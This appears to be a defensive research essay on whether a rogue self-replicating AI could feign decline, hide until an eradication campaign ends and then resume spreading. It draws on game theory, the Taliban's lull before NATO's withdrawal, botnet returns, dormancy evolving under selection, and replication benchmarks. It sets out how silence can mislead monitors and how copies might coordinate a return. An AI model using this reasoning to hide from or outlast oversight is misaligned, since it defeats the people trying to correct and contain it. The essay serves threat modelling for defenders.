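*The AI knows the rates.* A real AI would have to guess them, and uncertainty about μ makes a long wait more attractive than it would be if μ were known to equal its average. Suppose μ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.04, which averages to the baseline of 0.02. The chance of surviving 72.6 months in hiding is then 53 per cent, compared with 23 per cent if μ is certainly 0.02, because in half the cases nobody can find the copies. Uncertainty about λ likewise favours growing, since the watch may be weak, so the net effect could go either way. But a copy that has survived for years in hiding has some evidence that μ is low, and so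 has more reason to keep waiting than it had at the start.

The model treats escape as a random event, so an AI that has been growing for a year is no closer to it than one that has just begun. Actual growth would leave more copies, some of which could hide, and defenders would be less likely to remove them all during the wait. The model therefore probably understates what an AI could gain by growing early and then going quiet.

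The model assumes that the watch ends completely and never resumes, so a population escaping after the end date meets no resistance. In practice, ordinary security work would continue, defenders might restart the campaign when copies reappeared, and dormant copies may fail to restart. Each of these would reduce the 0.833 the AI is waiting for, so the model overstates the reward for hiding. A reduced permanent watch would lower that reward by design.

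*The end date is fixed in advance.* The model calculates only how the AI should respond to a given date. Defenders who expected this response would choose a different date, and the AI would expect that too. The problem would then be a game in which both sides choose their strategies.

### Published games with a hidden opponent

Researchers in computer security have solved games in which both sides choose their timing. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) models an intruder and the operator of a computer network. The intruder decides when to start the intrusion and when to stop it. The operator has a limited number of defensive moves, which in the paper's test network of 31 devices range from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic. The operator sees only security alerts, which the intruder can also see, and has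 to estimate from them how likely it is that an intrusion is under way.

Hammar and Stadler show that, under fairly general conditions, the operator's and the intruder's best replies both follow thresholds. The operator should act once the estimated probability of an intrusion is high enough. If the operator is sufficiently likely to act, the intruder should stay out, or leave if already inside. The rogue AI's choice is similar, in that a single number, V, determines whether it should take the risk.

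These models differ from the hunt for a rogue AI in what "stopping" means. When the operator stops, it takes a defensive measure against the intrusion and keeps looking. When the intruder stops, it breaks off the attack and the game ends. The intruder can therefore go quiet to avoid a loss, but not to return later to an unguarded network. Hammar's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, extends this line of work to advanced persistent threats, intruders who settle in for a long stay. The defender's aim there is still to respond well while keeping services running, not to decide when to end a search.

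Other security games come closer, each in one respect. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the attacker is already inside the network at a location the defender does not know, as at the start of an eradication campaign. But the defender chooses only where to place protection, not how long to maintain it. In *PowerAlert* (2017), the attacker chooses how long to suspend malicious activity while a verifier makes repeated checks, and a successful check ends the game. The gaps between checks are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, so the attacker's best timing is the same whenever it is calculated. When the end date is known, however, the rogue AI's best action with ten years left differs from its best action with one year left.

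The closest mathematical model of the defenders' problem is about fraud. *How to detect a salami slicer* (Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson, 2020) studies an account holder who may be losing small amounts to a thief. Her balance fluctuates at random, so she cannot tell a theft from ordinary noise. At any time she can pay a fixed cost to shut out any thief. The thief knows that he exists, sees the random fluctuations and chooses how fast to steal. If he does not exist, she is playing against what the paper calls a "ghost", much as defenders may be hunting an AI that died out years ago.

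The thief controls part of the evidence about himself, so he can make the account holder less suspicious by stealing nothing for a while. This is a simple form of feigned decline. Ekström and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The thief steals more slowly as her suspicion rises but never stops, and she shuts him out when the probability that he exists reaches a threshold. In one of their examples, with a discount rate of 0.05 and a cost of 3 for shutting him out, the threshold is about 68 per cent. If shutting him out costs more than about 3.96 at that discount rate, then in the equilibrium they find she does so at a random moment once she is suspicious enough, and more readily as her suspicion grows.

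A thief who only slows down is less troublesome than an AI that disappears, because he keeps leaving evidence. In equilibrium, the account holder's estimate that an active thief exists tends to rise over time, and she eventually acts. Unlike those hunting the AI, she loses nothing by watching, so she never has a reason to stop. Although the thief can lull her, he cannot hide until she stops watching.

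The salami-slicer game would match the defenders' problem if the account holder had to pay for every month of watching, could choose when to stop, and let the thief take what he likes afterwards. The end date would then depend on her beliefs, which the thief could influence by staying quiet. He would have something to wait for even if nobody announced a date.

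## Have human opponents gone quiet to bring a campaign to an end?

The thief in that game and the hidden copies in the illustrative model are theoretical, but people have faced similar choices. One case with unusually detailed records is the end of NATO's combat mission in Afghanistan. In *Security Transitions*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021) examined how insurgent violence changed as NATO first handed security over to Afghan forces and then withdrew its troops. They conclude that the Taliban probably held back until NATO had gone.

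### A departure in two steps

At the handover, Afghan forces took command of security in a district while NATO troops stayed to advise and support them. At the withdrawal, which usually came later, NATO closed its last base there. Insurgents who were too weak to fight should have stayed quiet after both steps, while those waiting for NATO to leave should have stayed quiet after the handover and attacked after the withdrawal.

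The Afghan government announced the handovers in five groups of districts, called tranches, between 2011 and 2014. The announcements were public, so the Taliban could follow the schedule.

Fetzer and colleagues had two independent sets of records. Declassified military logs recorded the time and place of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks between 2008 and 2014. Local contractors working for NATO surveyed residents every quarter from 2008 to 2016, reaching about 370,000 people in total.

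To measure the effect of the handover, they used difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in violence in districts that Afghan forces had taken over with the change over the same period in districts where NATO was still in charge. The comparison would mislead if violence had already been falling faster in the districts handed over first, which was a real possibility because NATO chose districts partly by how safe they were. But the trends before the handover were flat, and political considerations such as ethnic balance also influenced the choice.

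The withdrawal was harder to study, because NATO may have closed bases first where it expected calm. Fetzer and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that affected when NATO left a district but had no other effect on violence there. They used the district's travel distance from the nearest of ten military airports. Heavy equipment had to leave on large cargo aircraft, and only these airports could serve as hubs for them, so NATO tended to close remote bases first and work inwards. Even the base at Torkham, on the Pakistani border, sent most of its equipment 73 kilometres inland to Jalalabad and then another 185 to Bagram, from where it flew to Kuwait. Distance thus helps predict when NATO left a district, for reasons unrelated to how much fighting it expected there.

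After the handover, violence fell by 0.065 to 0.15 standard deviations, depending on the type of attack. (A standard deviation measures how much violence usually varied between districts and over time.) After the withdrawal, it rose by about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. Fetzer and colleagues describe the net rise over the two steps as about 0.3, but in their detailed estimates it was 0.3 for direct gunfire and nearer 0.6 for roadside bombs.

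Events with casualties fell by roughly a tenth after the handover and roughly doubled after the withdrawal. The size of the increase is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a rise of about 6 per cent to more than a tripling. For direct gunfire, the interval includes the possibility of no rise. A simple comparison without the instrument shows no rise. Fetzer and colleagues plausibly attribute this to NATO leaving promising districts early, but the evidence for the surge still depends on the instrument. If something else changed after 2011 in districts far from the ten airports, the estimate would be wrong. They tried to guard against this by adjusting for distance to any airport and to provincial borders.

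### An indicator the opponent does not control

The survey results are broadly consistent with the military logs. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the share of residents who gave each answer.

| What residents reported | Average share | Change after handover | Further change after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security has improved | 32% | +6.2 | −17.7 |
| The Taliban has grown weaker | 43% | +6.1 | −20.5 |
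| Afghan forces bring security | 51% | +4.4 | −12.1 |
| The Taliban controls the area | 19% | +0.9 | −6.7 |

Neither change in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero. At the handover, residents felt safer and thought the Taliban was getting weaker, but their answers about who controlled their area did not change. Fetzer and colleagues take this as a sign that the handover had not altered the fundamentals of the conflict.

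That reading makes sense because NATO was counting attacks, which the Taliban could reduce at short notice without giving up its hold on a village. Defenders who count sightings of active AI copies would have the same problem. They would do better with an indicator that changes only when the AI's actual strength changes.

But residents' answers about control did not change significantly when violence surged after the withdrawal either, and the estimate moved slightly in the wrong direction. The question may have measured something that stayed stable, or it may have been too insensitive to register a change. Some residents may also have been afraid to answer honestly. A useful indicator has to be one that the opponent can't manipulate and that changes when the opponent's strength does. Inspecting randomly chosen machines for stored copies of an AI might meet the first requirement. To check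 the second, defenders could plant harmless test files and see how many the inspectors find.

### Why a strong Taliban would imitate a weak one

Fetzer and colleagues explain the pattern with a small signalling game, a model in which one side uses the other's behaviour to infer something it cannot see. NATO could not observe how strong the Taliban was in each district compared with the Afghan forces who would soon face it alone. It had little intelligence about Taliban numbers. Up to a third of Afghan troops turned over each year, and NATO kept changing how it graded Afghan units. NATO did not see how those forces performed in command until the handover.

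In the game, the local Taliban group is either strong or weak, and only a strong group gains from attacking Afghan forces. NATO holds its fire during the handover, sees whether the group attacks, and then decides whether to keep its troops there. If the troops stay, attacking isn't worthwhile for either type of group.

A strong group that attacks during the handover gains something immediately, but it also reveals its strength, and NATO stays. If it holds back, it looks like a weak group, and NATO may leave. Fetzer and colleagues assume that the Taliban cares more about the period after the handover than about the handover, so a strong group does better by waiting, which they call "lying low", as long as its silence persuades NATO to go.

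Two numbers determine whether NATO goes. Let q be the probability, in NATO's view, that the group is strong. Let C be the cost of keeping troops in place, on a scale where renewed attacks after a withdrawal would cost NATO 1. If both types of group are quiet, leaving has an expected cost of q and staying costs C. The result is an equilibrium in which both types stay quiet and NATO leaves whenever

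q < C < 1.

Suppose that q is 0.3 and C is 0.4. NATO would stay if it knew that the group was strong, because 0.4 is less than 1. Since it doesn't know, it leaves, and the attacks resume three times in ten. NATO has learned nothing from the quiet period, because a strong group was as certain to be quiet as a weak one. The probability that a dangerous opponent remains is still 0.3, whereas under the standard rule it would have fallen with silence.

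Strong and weak groups can't both always stay quiet if NATO is more suspicious. Suppose q is 0.6 and C is still 0.4. If every strong group lay low, NATO would stay in quiet districts and lying low would achieve nothing. If no strong group lay low, quiet would prove weakness and NATO would leave, so a strong group would gain by lying low. The equilibrium is between these extremes. With these numbers, a strong group lies low about 44 per cent of the time, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that a quiet group is strong. NATO is then indifferent between staying and leaving, and it leaves only some of the time.

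Silence is therefore some evidence of weakness when NATO is suspicious, but none when NATO already thinks the danger is small compared with the cost of staying. In a long campaign against a rogue AI, officials who are tired of paying for monitoring and fairly sure that the AI has gone will be the most inclined to accept silence as confirmation, although a strategic AI would stay silent in that situation whether it was weak or strong.

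The game does not fit the history perfectly. In the model, NATO understands that quiet proves nothing and leaves because staying costs too much, but American defence officials at the time did draw conclusions from the quiet. A July 2013 Department of Defense report described Afghan forces as increasingly effective, citing the fact that they had lost no major bases or district centres.

Political leaders also called the transition "irreversible". If they meant it, the Taliban could not have changed the date and had no need to deceive anyone. Its fighters only had to save their strength until NATO left, much as hidden copies in the illustrative model survive until an announced end date without influencing it. Fetzer and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out a related explanation, in which the Taliban reduced violence to speed up the logistics of the departure, regardless of what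 NATO believed. They still prefer the signalling explanation because it matches the period when NATO stood back and watched.

The difference matters to defenders because ignoring an AI's silence works only against one of these motives. If the AI is quiet to influence their decision to end the hunt, they can remove that motive by not letting silence affect the decision, but this doesn't help if the AI is waiting out an end date they have already set.

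### Could the violence have fallen for another reason?

Violence may have fallen at first because the Taliban found it harder to recruit once its fighters were no longer facing foreigners, or because Afghan forces were better at working with local people. Fetzer and colleagues reject both explanations because neither explains why violence rose when NATO left.

A more serious rival explanation is that Afghan command and NATO support worked especially well together. This would explain both the fall, while districts had both, and the rise, after they lost the support. Fetzer and colleagues looked for signs of such a partnership. After the handover, residents did not report better behaviour by Afghan troops or more confidence that those troops could defeat the insurgents. American military spending on local development projects did not increase either. Air support, medical evacuation and bomb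 clearance were no more likely to follow an attack than before.

These tests weaken the rival explanation without eliminating it. Most of them check for an increase in support or an improvement that residents would notice. If NATO provided as much air support as before and Afghan commanders used it better, the tests could miss the benefit.

The estimates mostly held up when Fetzer and colleagues allowed for the possibility that violence had moved to neighbouring districts instead of falling. Residents also said in surveys that they felt safer, which makes it less likely that recorded attacks fell only because soldiers recorded a smaller share of them once Afghan forces were in command.

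None of this is direct evidence that the Taliban decided to hold back. Fetzer and colleagues infer that decision from where and when violence changed, not from captured orders or interviews with commanders. They also cite two historical parallels. Insurgent activity in Afghanistan declined after the Geneva Accords of 1988, then rebels attacked government compounds once Soviet troops had left in 1989. In Iraq, violence fell sharply after American forces handed operational control to Iraqi troops in September 2010, and it returned around the final withdrawal in December 2011. These parallels are suggestive, but they are short narratives without comparable district records, and the Soviet case included a formal ceasefire, so part of that lull was openly agreed.

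The Taliban also had an easier task than a rogue AI would. It never pretended to have disappeared, and on these estimates it reduced its attacks by only about a tenth. NATO underestimated its strength but knew it existed. An AI trying to appear extinct would have to stop nearly all visible activity, everywhere. The Afghan case is much better evidence that opponents time their activity to the end of a campaign than that they can stay completely silent.

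Forces used the reporting system less consistently after NATO's mission ended, so the combat records became patchy. Fetzer and colleagues could therefore study the surge but not its longer-term course. Defenders who dismantle their detection network on the day they declare success would create the same gap in their own records, when they most need to know whether they were right.

### Botnets that came back

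Police operations against botnets look more like the hunt for a self-copying AI. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that criminals control remotely, and a takedown usually means seizing the servers that send its commands. Some botnets have vanished after a takedown and reappeared months later, roughly as an AI feigning decline would. But their operators may also have gone quiet because they had nothing left to run. If they were only hiding, much of the old network should have survived and should resume work quickly, whereas a rebuilt network should start small, with new servers and newly infected devices.

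The most striking case is Emotet, malware that spread through spam email and whose operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals. Agencies from eight countries seized its infrastructure in January 2021, according to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*. HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* reports that police arrested two people and that German authorities used the captured infrastructure to uninstall the malware from infected devices on 25 April. *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) describes a few leftover emails in the weeks after the seizure, then nothing new until 15 November, almost ten months after the takedown.

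Most of the evidence suggests that Emotet's operators were rebuilding during the silence. The uninstall had removed the old infections, so the operators needed new ones, which they got through TrickBot, a separate botnet. Cisco Talos found that the first new campaigns were smaller than those Emotet had run at full strength. NetSec.news suggested that building infrastructure from scratch might explain the long silence. Security Affairs reported that the security firm AdvIntel believed the Conti ransomware gang had persuaded Emotet's former operator to revive the botnet. If the operator did need persuading, they were probably not just waiting for police to lose interest.

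Emotet had also seemed to retire several times before the takedown and returned each time, according to ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead*. Those pauses may be closer to deliberate hiding, but the operators could equally have been improving their software or taking a break.

Emotet returned because police had cleaned the infected computers but people who could recreate it remained free. A hunt for a rogue AI could fail in the same way if someone outside its reach kept the AI's weights and ran them again later. Defenders would see months of silence followed by new copies, and could easily conclude that the AI had been hiding.

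DanaBot, a program that steals banking details, is harder to classify. ZeroFox reports that the American-led Operation Endgame removed 300 of its servers and 650 domains, and that researchers spotted a new version on 10 November 2025. Paganini (2025), in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*, puts the gap at six months. The new version came with rebuilt infrastructure, so somebody had been working during the silence. The dates are consistent with them working as fast as they could or taking their time until attention faded.

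The operators of Lumma Stealer, which steals passwords and other data, did not pretend to have shut down. Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown* reports that after police and Microsoft disrupted Lumma in May 2025, its operators confirmed the takedown on underground forums but said their central server had escaped seizure. Lumma showed signs of recovery in early June and was operating at close to its earlier level by July. Trend Micro described a "steady and quiet resurgence", using "quiet" to mean that the operators used less conspicuous channels while the thefts continued.

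Lumma's operators had good reason to hurry, because a criminal service earns nothing while it is idle and may lose its customers. In the illustrative model, they have a high r, which makes a long wait unattractive. The rarity of clear feigning among these botnets is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI that loses little by waiting would feign decline.

Kimwolf, a botnet made up largely of Android television boxes, may never have gone quiet. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reports that the network company Lumen blocked more than 550 control servers belonging to Kimwolf and its parent botnet in four months, and that the operators restored service within hours each time. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice announced a larger operation against four botnets, including Kimwolf, that had together infected at least 3 million devices,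 according to The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026).

That August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported that a new version had been active since February, a month before the seizure. Researchers did not know whether the same people had made it. Anyone tracking only the older versions could have mistaken their collapse in March for success, without the new version's operators needing to hide.

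## Can selection produce the same silence without any plan?

A population of AI copies could go quiet without anyone planning it, because defenders find conspicuous copies sooner. A few lineages, each a copy and its descendants, might happen to stay hidden, perhaps because of a fault or an unusual instruction. Each month, defenders would then remove a larger share of the growing lineages than of the hidden ones. The survivors would become harder to find on average, even if no copy changed its behaviour.

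This can happen quickly. The table follows 10,000 lineages, of which 99 per cent are growing and 1 per cent are hidden. After allowing for any replacements, defenders reduce the growing group at a rate of 0.5 a month and the hidden group at 0.02. These rates, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Months of searching | Growing lineages left | Hidden lineages left | Hidden share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
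| 0 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| 6 | 493 | 89 | 15% |
| 12 | 25 | 79 | 76% |
| 18 | 1 | 70 | 98% |

The hidden lineages never multiply, and they make up most of the survivors after a year only because nearly all the others are gone. After 18 months, defenders would be chasing the last growing lineage and could easily think they had almost finished, even though about 70 hidden lineages remained. Reducing those 70 to one would take almost 18 more years.

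Over the first year, the average removal rate across surviving lineages falls from 0.495 to 0.134 a month. Defenders who kept using the early rate would become overconfident, just as they would if a growing copy had switched to hiding.

A weaker campaign has less of this effect. If growing lineages replaced most of their losses and declined at a net rate of only 0.1 a month, hidden lineages would be under 3 per cent of the survivors after a year. But nearly 3,000 growing lineages would remain, so defenders have no reason to pursue visible copies less aggressively. They should, however, expect the lineages that survive a successful campaign to be unusually hard to find.

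All this requires hiding to be a lasting trait that copies pass on. If every copy were equally likely to be quiet in any month, a search would not favour some lineages over others. Cadotte (2026), an independent researcher, notes in the preprint *Evolutionary AI Control* that AI systems could pass on their model weights, code, instructions or working notes, including any changes to them. Cadotte compares safeguards to antibiotics, which can clear susceptible microbes and leave resistant ones to start the next infection. But to show that a deployed AI population was evolving this way, researchers would need evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Cadotte regards the timing of any such evolution as uncertain.

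Even if selection leaves only quiet copies, they are dangerous only if they become active again. To have the same effect as feigned decline, selection would have to favour copies that resume spreading at about the time the watch ends, and bacteria have evolved something similar.

### Bacteria that wait out an antibiotic

Ampicillin kills bacteria when they try to divide, so a dormant cell can survive a dose that would kill a growing one. Biologists call this tolerance, as distinct from resistance, which lets cells grow while the drug is present. In *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations* (2014), Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues studied how tolerance evolves in *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. They exposed cultures to high concentrations of ampicillin for three, five or eight hours, then washed out the drug and let the survivors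 regrow for the rest of a 23-hour cycle. They repeated the cycle at least eight times.

Afterwards they measured the lag time, which is how long a dormant cell takes to start growing in fresh medium. In each case, the average had risen to roughly the length of the exposure. Cells that started growing too early died, and those that started too late fell behind others that were already dividing.

The change was genetic. According to the review *Evolution of Bacterial Tolerance Under Antibiotic Treatment*, the evolved strains had eight mutations between them, and reversing three restored the original lag time.

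*Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* (Camacho Mateu, Sireci and Muñoz, 2021) reproduced the main results in a computer simulation. The simulated cells could detect the drug and go dormant, but they couldn't anticipate when it would be removed. Each cell woke after a random delay, whose average it inherited from its parent with some variation. This was enough for the population's average delay to approach the length of the exposure.

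In the real cultures, a few cells stayed dormant far longer than the treatment lasted. Camacho Mateu and colleagues reproduced this by assuming that cells with longer delays had offspring that varied more. If something similar were true of AI copies, a watch somewhat longer than previous ones would still miss a few.

The experiment also differs from a single eradication campaign because its bacteria had been through many treatments of the same length, regrowing after each. In a first campaign against a rogue AI, selection could make the population quiet, but it could not time its return to the end of the watch, because no lineage would have survived an earlier ending. A series of campaigns of equal length, each abandoned while some copies survived, would be much more like the experiment. The survivors would regrow each time and produce new variants for the next campaign to select from.

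Harsher treatment might change the outcome abruptly. In *When to wake up?*, Himeoka and Mitarai (2021) analysed bacteria that face antibiotics at random and found that the best lag time can jump as exposure becomes more likely, longer or more deadly.

Bacterial tolerance has no straightforward remedy either. A National Geographic article that quotes Nathalie Balaban, whose laboratory ran the experiment, suggests keeping antibiotic levels high for as long as possible but warns that this might encourage resistance. In the cultures, tolerance came first and resistance to ampicillin appeared after many more cycles. The equivalent of resistance in a rogue AI would be copies that could spread unnoticed, which would worry defenders more than dormant ones. The article also suggests developing drugs that kill dormant cells, which for AI copies would mean raising μ.

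### Eggs that outlast a crop rotation

Farmers may have accidentally caused similar selection over decades. The northern corn rootworm, *Diabrotica barberi*, lays its eggs mainly in cornfields, where they normally spend one winter in the soil before hatching. The larvae feed on corn roots, so they starve if farmers plant soybeans the next year.

Some eggs, however, stay dormant for two winters or more, a trait called extended diapause. Under a two-year rotation, they hatch when the corn is back. Geisert and Meinke (2013), in *Frequency and Distribution of Extended Diapause in Nebraska Populations of Diabrotica barberi*, report that a 1965 Minnesota study found the trait in 0.3 per cent of the population, whereas later studies found it in 40 to 50 per cent in some areas. The studies did not track a single population over time, so they give only a rough idea of the increase.

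To see how common the trait was in Nebraska, Geisert and Meinke collected females from eight sites in 2008 and again in 2009. They kept the eggs at 5°C for about six months to simulate winter, then warmed them and counted how many hatched. They repeated the process for a second year. The average hatch after one winter ranged from 4.5 to 42.5 per cent, depending on the site and year. In the 2008 collection, 57 per cent of the eggs from Lancaster County still looked normal after the second hatch, compared with 4 per cent from Sherman County.

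The pattern partly supports crop rotation as the cause. In four eastern counties where extended diapause was common, farmers harvested 0.92 hectares of soybeans for every hectare of corn, compared with 0.36 in two central counties where it was less common. But Jefferson County had a ratio of 0.96 and relatively little extended diapause, while Nance County had a ratio of only 0.54 and a lot of it. Geisert and Meinke suggest that insects carrying the trait may have spread from the north. They describe selection by crop rotation as a possible mechanism. *Development of a nondiapausing strain of northern corn rootworm*, a later paper, considers the connection likely.

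Selection has not made every egg wait. All the Nebraska populations included females whose eggs differed in how readily they hatched after one winter. In another study that Geisert and Meinke describe, a laboratory colony bred for ten years to produce eggs that hatch after one winter still produced a few that waited longer. The researchers in that study suggested that this variety is useful because farmers do not always plant the expected crop.

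Such variety has a general explanation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models individuals who each take one of two actions, only one of which will succeed in the coming generation. If they all take the same action, the lineage eventually dies out. The lineage grows fastest when the share taking each action equals the probability that it will succeed. Biologists call this bet-hedging.

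A population that hedges in this way never goes completely silent, because some members are always active. If AI copies evolved under an irregular search, defenders might therefore keep seeing a little activity. That would be a nuisance, but they would at least know from it that the AI had survived.

Crop rotation also selected for a trait other than dormancy. *Models of Diabrotica Populations* describes how the related western corn rootworm evolved to lay eggs in other crops as well as corn, so that some of its larvae hatched where corn would be planted next. Similarly, a search that covered some places better than others might favour AI copies in the neglected places, whether or not they were dormant.

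Rotation still works fairly well. In *Extended Diapause in Northern Corn Rootworm* (2023), Mark Jeschke, an agronomy manager at the seed company Pioneer, calls it highly effective even against rootworms with extended diapause. But the trait still causes trouble. In August 2025, University of Minnesota Extension reported numerous cases of damage in fields newly returned to corn, though it had no exact figures for how common the trait was in the state.

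### Programs that stopped copying during a test

Of the three cases, the one most like an AI population involves software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who run evolution on computers. In one account, Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying self-copying programs that mutate and compete. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster.

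Ofria wanted to prevent the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. After each mutation, he paused the system and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If it copied itself faster than its parent, he removed it. This appeared to work at first, but then copying rates in the main population began to rise.

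The test always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in the main environment. Programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the test inputs and copied quickly otherwise. Ofria had removed the mutants that copied quickly during the test, so these programs survived. Lehman and colleagues describe this behavior as "playing dead", although the programs were not aware of the test.

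He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so the programs could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because programs now performed the useful tasks at random, only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then benefit from the tasks in the main environment.

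Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues give no figures for how long either form of evasion took to evolve, so the story is better evidence that this can happen than that it is common.

Randomizing the content of a test may stop copies from recognizing it, but a copy that is active only some of the time can still pass by luck. A copy that is active half the time has about a one in two chance of escaping a single inspection, but only about a one in a thousand chance of escaping ten independent inspections. Observing the same lineage repeatedly is therefore much more useful than running one well-disguised test. It is less useful against copies that stay inactive for years, since no number of checks for activity would find them.

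### Keeping every copy quiet

Staying quiet improves a copy's chance of survival whatever the others do. But feigning decline may require every copy to stay quiet, because a single active one may be enough to keep the search going. The more separate groups of copies there are, the more likely at least one will reveal itself.

If n independent groups each break their silence at a monthly rate b, the chance that all of them stay silent for t months is exp(−nbt). The table sets b to 0.001, which means a single group would break its silence about once in 83 years. It sets t to 72.6, the number of months for which hiding was worthwhile in the illustrative model.

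| Independent groups | Average time to the first break | Chance of total silence for 72.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 months | 93% |
| 10 | 100 months | 48% |
| 100 | 10 months | 0.07% |

For a hundred groups to have an even chance of all staying silent that long, each could break cover only about once in 870 years on average. A large population is harder to eradicate than a small one, but it is also much less likely to appear extinct.

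One break does not necessarily expose the other groups, but it restarts any count of quiet months, so they have to wait longer.

Removing the groups that break cover can also leave a more disciplined population. Suppose that one of a hundred groups breaks cover at a rate of 0.1 a month, while the other 99 never do. The first break still comes after ten months on average, just as it does when all hundred groups share the risk equally. But once defenders have found and removed that one group, they would see years of quiet and might wrongly conclude that they had caught the last survivor.

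### How alike are copies of the same model?

The calculation assumes that the groups behave independently. If all hundred responded identically to everything, they would count as one group and have a 93 per cent chance of staying silent. When they did reveal themselves, they would all do so at once.

Copies of one model behave more alike than people do. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. They told some simply to answer, some to match an unseen partner's answer and some to differ from it. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

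| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The averages combine very different results. When told to match, copies of one model agreed 92 per cent of the time and copies of another only 39 per cent. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement under all three instructions.

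Copies are also more likely to act alike when they receive the same information. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four copies, each of which decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group did best if a third of its members took part. Each copy's prompt included an identifying number that was irrelevant to the task. When all four copies received the same number, 91 per cent of GPT-6 Sol groups chose unanimously, compared with the 19 per cent expected from independent decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave similar results. When each copy received a different random number, the groups performed about as well as if their members had chosen independently.

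The models apparently used the number to decide, so two copies with the same weights can act almost as one or almost independently, depending on a detail in what they read. Copies scattered across many machines would see different files, faults and network traffic, so they would probably act as some number of groups between one and a hundred.

None of these experiments measured how well copies can stay silent. Doing nothing is an obvious choice, and copies might agree on it much more often than on a city. But they would also have to keep choosing it. A copy that decided afresh every month and stayed silent 99 per cent of the time would still break its silence ten times as often as the example assumes.

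Agreeing on when to return may be harder than agreeing to be quiet. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents stopped coordinating when they lost access to shared files. Copies that could not exchange messages would have to choose the same date independently. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinated without communication at least as well as people, but consistently failed at tasks that required numerical common sense. Identical copies might still calculate the same date from the same information. But if only some believed that the watch had ended, the first to return would alert defenders.

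A planned silence is easiest to maintain when the copies are identical, whereas selection depends on differences between them. Variation also makes the copies harder to find, because a method that finds one may not find the others. If the copies were identical, defenders who captured one might learn how to recognize the rest. A rogue AI could begin with identical copies that gradually lost the ability to act together as they changed.

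### Many generations or one decision

Selection can only favour a trait that already exists or arises by chance. In the first example, 1 per cent of the lineages were hidden at the start, and they became the majority after 9.6 months. At the same rates, a trait that began in one lineage in a million would need about 29 months to become the majority. But a population of 10,000 lineages would probably contain no such lineage, and searching would then remove the growing lineages without leaving a hidden remnant.

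Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion. In their model, adaptation by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at the start. Adaptation is faster if individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. If learning is effective enough, it is faster still when they also generate and test several variations of themselves and keep the best. Lo and Zhao proved these results mathematically for a simple choice between two actions, and they did not measure how quickly real AI systems adapt.

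A single reasoning system that understood the watch would end could go quiet during the first campaign, without any of its copies having survived an earlier one. It could also revise its plans as soon as defenders announced a new end date. The bacteria needed repeated exposures to adjust to a schedule, and a population without foresight would have to adapt again if defenders changed the schedule.

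Selection and planning can also work together. If some copies predict defenders' actions better than others, a search may remove the worse predictors first. The survivors might then plan well, even though no one designed them to and most of the original population could not.

The difference affects what defenders can achieve by promising to keep watching. A believable promise may draw out a copy that is waiting for the watch to end, but not one that has no plan and was left behind when defenders removed the louder copies. Defenders have to find that copy while it is still hidden, at the rate μ.

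## Could today's AI systems hide, wait and return?

An AI that planned to outlast monitoring would have to copy itself to new machines, find computing power, survive an investigation, judge whether the monitoring had ended, and keep to its plan for months. None of the experiments and investigations described below recorded an AI population faking its collapse, but they show AI systems managing parts of the task, some far better than others.

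In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, set out several of these steps in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considered how AI agents (systems that act through software tools) might earn money, buy processors and evade shutdown, and found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale. METR was writing about future systems, and researchers have since tested some of the steps.

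### Copying onto new machines

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a benchmark called RepliBench for the skills that self-replication requires. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining computing resources and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto those resources and keep access to them. Keeping access matters most to a hidden copy, because waiting achieves nothing if the copy loses its machine.

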